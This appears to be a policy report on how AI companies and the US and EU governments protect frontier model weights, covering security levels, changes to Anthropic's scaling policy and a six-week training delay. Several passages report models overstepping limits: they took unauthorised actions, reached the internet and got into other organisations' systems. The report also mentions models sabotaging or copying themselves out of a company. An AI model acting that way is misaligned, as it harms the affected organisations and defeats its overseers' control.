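| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state | xAI described this as already in place |

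No company has set a date for moving to a higher security level. A new requirement takes effect when the company judges that a model has become capable enough, so the company controls the deadline as well as the standard. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it was hard to define. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools have greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should apply only to runaway acceleration. But its "moonshot" security projects and one of its requirements for outside review depend on that threshold, so a narrower definition can postpone both.

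*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), done for the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. On risk treatment, the part that includes protecting weights from theft, the median was 21 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would have scored 54 percent, so companies could promise much more by copying each other. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may have defences it never promised. Anthropic's score also applies to a policy that it replaced about two months later.

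California law gives companies a reason to keep their security commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date than a promise to provide appropriate protection.

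Outsiders rely mainly on each company's own account of whether it has kept its commitments, and Anthropic publishes the most information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted public version from August, has a section on weight security, no longer than a page, in its chapter on misaligned models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 that by January 2027 its own tests would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bounty programme had. In October it reported that it had met the goal. Outsiders can follow a goal like that because it has a date and a measure, even though Anthropic did the measuring. The policy contains neither for a higher level of weight security.

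### What levels they have reached

Estimates of labs' actual security are rare and rough. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish estimated that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and Thiergart gave the same range in May 2025. Thiergart added that a few advanced labs might be starting on SL4 and that some were far behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly. Neither estimate came with a method or a list of companies, so the two can't establish a trend, though their similarity may mean that progress was slow over those 15 months.

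Thiergart also mentioned that some labs' weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to end. SL2 prohibits storing weights there, so those labs had not fully met SL2, whatever their other defences.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) discusses several incidents in which the company's models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" as well as two faults in the models' behaviour. In three of the incidents, models running without their usual limits on hacking reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The misconfiguration doesn't mean that the weights were exposed, but it was a failure to keep machines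 reliably cut off from the internet, which SL4 and SL5 depend on.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023. Some changes made the policy harder to check. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a list of specific ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they should achieve. This lets the company adapt its defences but gives outsiders fewer specific measures to check. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each higher level by the time it had built models at the level below.

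On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to require protection against fewer kinds of insiders. Until then, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new wording also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state, regardless of skill. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it put ASL-3 into force for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

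Anthropic argued that jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft by staff. It also argued that when a model can do the work of junior AI researchers, the main danger is sabotage by the model inside the company, which requires no theft. These are reasonable arguments about which harms are likely, and they don't show that Anthropic weakened any actual defence. It may have realised that it couldn't truthfully claim to stop a trained spy on its staff, but that would mean it changed its promise to fit its defences a week before it had to keep that promise. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point despite the similar name.

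Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. The May 2025 version still opened with what Anthropic summarised as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The new version turned protection against the strongest states from a company requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's leaders had seen a reasonable chance that the requirement would apply within two years, and the company dropped it before it did.

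Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither situation looks likely soon. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about what its competitors were doing.

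Some revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Google and OpenAI have kept some flexibility in a different way, by tying their standards to those of other companies. Google makes an exception for models that others protect less, and OpenAI reserved the right in its April 2025 framework to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

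Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They write that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a log of changes. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is one reason its retreats are easy to list. It would therefore look less consistent than a company that quietly replaced its framework every year.

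### The six-week delay

Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He cited weight security and alignment as the main reasons and said no incident had prompted the decision. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he may extend the delay if the company's progress by January doesn't satisfy him.

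He announced other measures at the same time (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has limited internal use of one frontier model until it finishes more tests. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve future ones.

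Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

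Amodei's figure is for the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland's is for the delay until AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic keeps doing smaller-scale research during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts. Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much of the delay this research would make up for. Amodei wrote "some (but far from all)", while the project's figures imply about 95 percent, as far as dangerous capabilities are concerned. The accuracy of the project's model depends on its assumptions about how much progress depends on each large training run. Anthropic knows more about that than any outsider, but it also has an interest in making the delay look large.

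Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on its length. By the earlier break-even reasoning about security in general, a developer with a six-month lead that really lost six weeks would need to cut the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to come out ahead. If it lost only three days, it would need a cut of less than 2 points. So if Lifland is right, the delay was well worth it from a China hawk's point of view, because even a small improvement in weight security would make up for the lost time. Safety advocates who wanted the extra time got very little of it.

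The 14-day wait may cause more delay, although it has nothing to do with theft. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a takeoff, when AI was rapidly improving AI, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

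A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) doubted that the delay hurt Anthropic, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would now post-train them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower after such a public statement. Anthropic has published nothing that rules out the first commenter's explanation. Chips that aren't pretraining one model can refine another or serve customers, so the delay hurts the company mainly by making its next model arrive later rather than by leaving chips idle.

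### What the company would have paid for anyway

A developer that cared only about profit would still pay for SL2 and much of SL3, because criminals and competitors want its weights. Spending to stop the most capable states would be the clearest sign that a company was paying to protect more than its own interests, since much of the harm from theft by a state would fall on other people.

The costs that have become public don't divide neatly, as the table shows.

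| What the company gave up | Commercial reason | What an outside concern might explain |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026: Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two | Their models had got into other organisations' systems, which invited lawsuits and regulation | Little |
| Anthropic moved more than 100 engineers to safety and security work | Reliable models sell better, and a stolen model loses value | Perhaps the number |
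| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Misuse could bring another government order like the one in June | Part of it |
| Anthropic put off pretraining for at least six weeks | Better security protects an expensive model | Most of it, if the delay was a real one |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Goodwill | Nearly all of it, though the company calls it an experiment and can end it |

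Both summer pauses, which Nolan (2026) reported in September, followed incidents with the companies' own models. They show that developers will stop training when something has gone wrong, which is much easier to justify to investors than stopping as a precaution.

The staff transfer is the hardest cost to judge. If each of the 100 people cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, the bill would be $100 million. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19. The salaries are therefore a minor expense, but the transfer still matters because these people built the frontier models. Anthropic has not said how many of them will work on weight security. Engineers from pretraining and inference are also unlikely to have the experience of state-level hacking groups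 that RAND wants on an SL4 security team.

Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, after dipping below the offering price a week earlier. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have liked something else in the essay, such as the proposed limits on every developer. Still, if the shares rose on the news, it is not obvious that Anthropic made a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which gave it another reason to make a visible gesture.

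Amodei thinks a measure can count even if it doesn't hurt the company. In his essay, he described a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract the best recruits and competitors then copy them. If that works, the benefits of good security offset its cost, and whether Anthropic acted from concern or self-interest matters less than whether other companies follow. He also claimed that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

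The Race to the Top is weakest at the upper security levels. Recruits and customers can reward a company for practices they can see, but few of them can tell SL3 from SL4. A company therefore gains the least reputation from the most expensive measures, which Anthropic also says it can't promise alone.

### What companies could disclose

An outside assessor could check each developer against RAND's list and report the security level it has reached for its weights. Since companies would object that publishing a low level invites attacks, they could instead give the result to a government agency, which would publish how many of the leading developers had reached each level. A yearly count would replace the guesses of Ladish and Thiergart and show whether any developer was moving towards SL4.

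Companies could also publish the share of their staff who work on security, which readers could compare with the minimum RAND suggests for SL3. Anthropic could say how many of its reassigned engineers went to weight security and, in a year, how many are still there.

The most useful disclosure about the six-week delay would have to come before January. Anthropic could list the security improvements it wants to finish before pretraining starts, in terms too general to help a thief. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company could then say whether the improvements were finished when training began, and whether the chips and data for the run were ready in November. If the chips and data weren't ready, Anthropic lost much less than six weeks to the delay.

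Every developer could keep a public log of changes to its framework and state in each entry whether it expects a model to reach the affected threshold within the next few months. With such a log, readers of Anthropic's revised footnote in May 2025 would have known that the standard it relaxed was about to take effect.

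## What governments have paid for security

A government that wants AI companies to guard their model weights can make statements, offer help, spend money or pass a binding rule. Statements take almost no resources, while help takes up the time of scarce specialists. In the US, spending needs a vote in Congress. A binding rule uses up political goodwill, because the companies that must obey it will complain. By December 2026 the US government had made many statements and offered a fair amount of help. Its main binding rule on the subject applies only to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, and no public budget appears to set aside money for protecting private labs' weights.

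### What a serious effort would cost

The most detailed request for money comes from Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study of model weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national programme to make SL5 achievable. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate it.

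The programme has five parts. For software, the NSA and CISA would help labs audit the code they run, including code from outside suppliers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that critical ones behave as intended. For hardware, the government would release some of the anti-tampering technology it has kept from companies, and the Commerce Department would trace AI components from factory to data centre, including their shipping routes. For personnel, CISA and the agency that runs the Pentagon's background checks would design screening for staff with sensitive access. That might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

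The fourth part would test whether the rest worked. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The attackers would sometimes start with an employee's credentials, to test whether the defences hold against a rogue insider.

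Most of the money would go to the fifth part, secure buildings. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. It would then build full-scale SL5 data centres, which it would own and operate with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion over three years, the annual cost would be about 1 percent of the roughly $900 billion Congress authorised for defence in fiscal 2026.

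Nevo argues that the government should pay because companies acting alone will spend too little. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer.

Nevo argues that the sprint need not slow research, because the government would develop the tools now and decide later whether anyone had to use them. Hawks and safety advocates could most easily fund this part of the security agenda together, since they would not have to settle their argument about pace first. But the tools help only if they are used in time. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could shelter a model that turns out after training to be critical, though a spy who had copied the weights during training would already have them.

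### What the White House offered

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended working with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan also included a pledge on testing, and in May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the government early access to new models. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreement to a promise the administration had made in July 2025. Such tests measure what a model can do and don't show whether anyone could steal it.

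On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that makes protecting American intellectual property from theft a core aim but disclaims mandatory licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers to let the government and some infrastructure operators use advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Early access comes with requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and secrecy. Outsiders can't judge how strict the requirements are because the administration does not plan to publish the framework it agreed with the companies, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

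Three days later, the White House issued the order that deals most directly with lab security. Section 4(c) of its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint test attacks, help with vetting staff, better protection for data centres, and security research that companies can't do alone.

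This list overlaps heavily with Nevo's, but the wording makes it much weaker. Because the partnerships "may" include these measures, an agency could comply by offering only one of them. A company that declines a partnership loses nothing under section 4(c). Test attacks would be joint exercises, and the memorandum doesn't oblige a company to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

Two other sections are firmer but protect the government's own systems. One requires a plan for high-security computing facilities for the military and intelligence agencies, and the other requires baseline AI security practices for the same agencies. Neither covers a private lab's training clusters unless an agency extends it to them. The whole memorandum is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in presidential orders that means agencies must fund the work from what Congress gives them.

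NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had made threats to the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the priority would mean more resources and personnel, according to ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*. The public text of NSPM-11 gives priority to studying foreign AI rather than to catching spies at American labs. The older priority may survive in a classified annex, which was due in early September. In July, however, Defense One noted that the White House had told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies but had set up no equivalent framework for AI.

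Outside experts who welcomed the memorandum concentrated on other parts of it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) contains separate assessments by former NSA and Pentagon officials. Vinh Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law and to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation, but he does not list protecting the labs.

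### What followed the deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, and no agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) by early December. Some may exist unannounced, because the NSA rarely names the companies it works with. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, but he didn't say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme.

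On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't break into other systems. None of the duties in Mascellino's account concerns the theft of weights, although the companies could ask the auditors to cover it.

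Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, but it says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies. It adopted its charter on October 15, which set another 120-day deadline, February 12, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

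A reporting system could become the most useful result of the autumn. If it covers attempts to copy weights, the government would learn about break-ins that California's law lets companies keep to themselves. But unless a law requires companies to report, the system would depend on their willingness to do so, and a company whose best model has just been stolen has strong reasons to delay.

The government's choice of agencies to protect AI is awkward. In August, a report urged it to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). But *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible role in that task force when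 Trump announced it. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reported. Prosecutors can deter some thieves, but they act after a theft has happened.

The request to pause cryptography research, which VandeHei linked partly to fear of Chinese theft, was a cheaper way for officials to deal with poorly secured labs. It cost the government almost nothing and put the burden on the companies' research, whereas securing the labs would have taken years and government money.

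### Standards still in draft

NIST is adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. The project will cover components such as training data and model weights, and one of its five planned documents is for companies that develop AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the agency published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of a document on using predictive AI, not the one for developers. In its next update, in October, NIST renamed the project to match the president's vocabulary.

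The SL5 Task Force's draft standard builds on the same catalogue, so a non-profit group has gone further on securing frontier labs than NIST, which is responsible for the catalogue. NIST is behind partly because its work has to serve every organisation that uses AI, and partly because the government has attached little urgency to the part for developers.

### What Congress passed

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, introduced in the U.S. House on June 11, 2025, is the bill that best represents the coalition. Two Republicans, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi, sponsored it. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version. The bill would have the NSA write an AI security "playbook" that, according to PYMNTS, would cover protecting model weights, reducing insider threats, controlling network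 access and countering espionage. The NSA would report to the intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later.

People from both camps supported the bill for their own reasons. On the hawks' side, Moolenaar said that "the U.S. must win the AI race", MeriTalk reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, endorsed the bill in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*, which MacKenzie announced on its behalf. Neither side had to give anything up, because a playbook imposes nothing on companies and requires only staff time from the government.

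Congress then passed a similar measure. Section 6601 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the NSA's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. A later administration can't cancel this requirement by memorandum, but labs are free to ignore the guidance.

Section 1513 of the same law has more force. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys and to put them into its contracts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the standards will cover source code, model weights and the methods used to develop a model. The strictest will apply to the most capable systems and will be comparable to the protections for national security systems. The risks listed in the section include theft, tampering and poisoned data,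 according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* counts Section 1513 as a success, so the section also has backing from AI safety advocates.

The section covers a model only when the Pentagon acquires it, so it leaves out the unreleased models that hawks most fear losing. It also gives the government no power over labs that don't sell to the Pentagon. According to Nguyen, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. When the Pentagon ends a contract for such reasons, it also loses its contractual power over that company's security.

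The Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the security requirements, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). That rule is sensible for ordinary software, but it could weaken protection for frontier models if officials count only the Pentagon's own losses from a theft and ignore the harm to others.

Other proposals mention weights but have not become law. S. 4656, a Senate bill, would treat the theft or exfiltration of weights as a "covered incident" at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The definition includes some cases in which a model acts autonomously, so it also reflects safety advocates' worry that a model could copy itself out of a company's systems. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June lists theft by hostile countries, the copying of weights and systematic querying among the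 risks of advanced AI.

Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Those powers mainly concern what a model can do, but a regulator might also treat bad security as a reason to block a model. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see how staff handle the weights. Whether either would happen depends on rules that haven't been written.

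### What federal action covers

The table sets Nevo's five parts beside the closest public action by the federal government.

| Part of Nevo's sprint | What it would require | Closest public action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Government audits of labs' code; research on rewriting and proving software | NSPM-11 allows joint research with willing companies |
| Hardware | Release of anti-tampering technology; full map of the supply chain | Section 1513 covers supply-chain risks in AI the Pentagon buys |
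| Personnel | Federal screening methods for sensitive AI jobs | NSPM-11 offers vetting help to willing companies |
| Facilities | Feasibility study, pilots, then SL5 data centres for tens of billions | NSPM-11 orders a roadmap for the agencies' own secure computing |
| Operations | Quarterly attacks by state-level teams, with mandatory fixes | NSPM-11 allows joint exercises; the NSA reviews unreleased models |

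The NSA's model reviews come closest to compulsion, since the administration has held some models back. But these reviews assess what a model can do, so they can't replace a test attack on the company that holds it.

### Rules from California and the European Union

The general legal duties to protect weights come from places where China hawks have had less influence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by accurately describing modest defences.

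The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires a company to name the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. METR (2025) reads the code as requiring a company's published framework to describe how it will meet this commitment. Under the code, companies will also often have to adopt at least the state of the art, which could put some pressure on them to match a more careful competitor's security practices.

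The code exempts a model from the security commitment if someone has published the weights of a more capable one, which follows the sceptics' reasoning about open-weight models. With open models a few months behind closed ones, the exemption could free a company from the commitment soon after a model comes out. This is reasonable for the model itself, because its theft would then add little danger, but the company needs the same guards, networks and staff to protect its next model.

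Neither law limits its protection to American interests. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently capable model in Europe must secure it too, which serves the goals of safety advocates but not those of China hawks.

### Why so little money has moved

The coalition has produced a lot of policy text, including one clause that binds Pentagon suppliers, but no visible budget. The alliance may have contributed little even to the text. Moolenaar and his colleagues had reasons to sponsor the playbook whether or not a safety group endorsed it, and Congress puts security clauses into defence laws every year.

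Opposition to mandates is the best-documented explanation for the lack of rules. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Two days later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulation and urged cooperation to counter China, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). Some hawks also prefer cooperation to regulation, which divides the coalition on mandates, the measure that would cost the government the least money. The administration has power over labs, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but it has used that power to control who gets access to models, not to require better security.

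But opposition to mandates can't explain the missing money, because a feasibility study or a government-built pilot site wouldn't force anything on companies. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (September 2026), Klare interprets the June directives as a move towards a more cautious, custodial stance. A government taking custody of a technology would normally expect to spend something on guarding it.

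Company resistance is a weaker explanation. Several developers have asked Washington for intelligence, help and computing power, and they would be unlikely to refuse a free defence against Chinese spies. They might well resist the parts of Nevo's plan that give the government control, such as quarterly attacks with mandatory fixes or government-owned data centres, but there is little public evidence that anyone has pressed them hard enough on those points to find out.

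Some spending could be secret. The US government publishes its total intelligence budget but not what the NSA spends to protect particular industries, and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. The NSA could already be paying for test attacks on AI labs. Secrecy is less likely to hide the largest item, a set of SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, because building them would involve land, power, builders and several committees in Congress.

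Timing explains a little more of the low spending. The memorandum came in June, when agencies had already planned the following year's budgets. Nevo's programme starts with a study and small pilots, so even a government committed to it would have spent little by December. Neither reason will apply to the next budget.

### What would show real payment

The next budget request, due by law in early February, will be the first test of whether the administration plans to fund this work. A line for a feasibility study of an SL5 data centre would show that it had started on the option Nevo describes, while money for a pilot site would show that it intended to complete it. If the spending is classified, the intelligence committees could still disclose whether the government spends more than, say, $100 million a year on protecting private AI companies.

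The agencies could also report, without naming companies, how many accepted help under section 4(c), how many test attacks the NSA ran, and what share of the critical weaknesses the companies had fixed six months later. The last figure matters most, because the partnership has required nothing of a company that leaves those weaknesses unfixed.

When the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end in February, it will be clear whether its reporting system covers attempted theft of weights. Section 1513 will start to matter once a contract for a frontier model includes the new terms, especially if they cover the internal systems on which the company trains its next model. If a company turned down such a contract because of the security terms, that would be good evidence that the terms had begun to burden companies.
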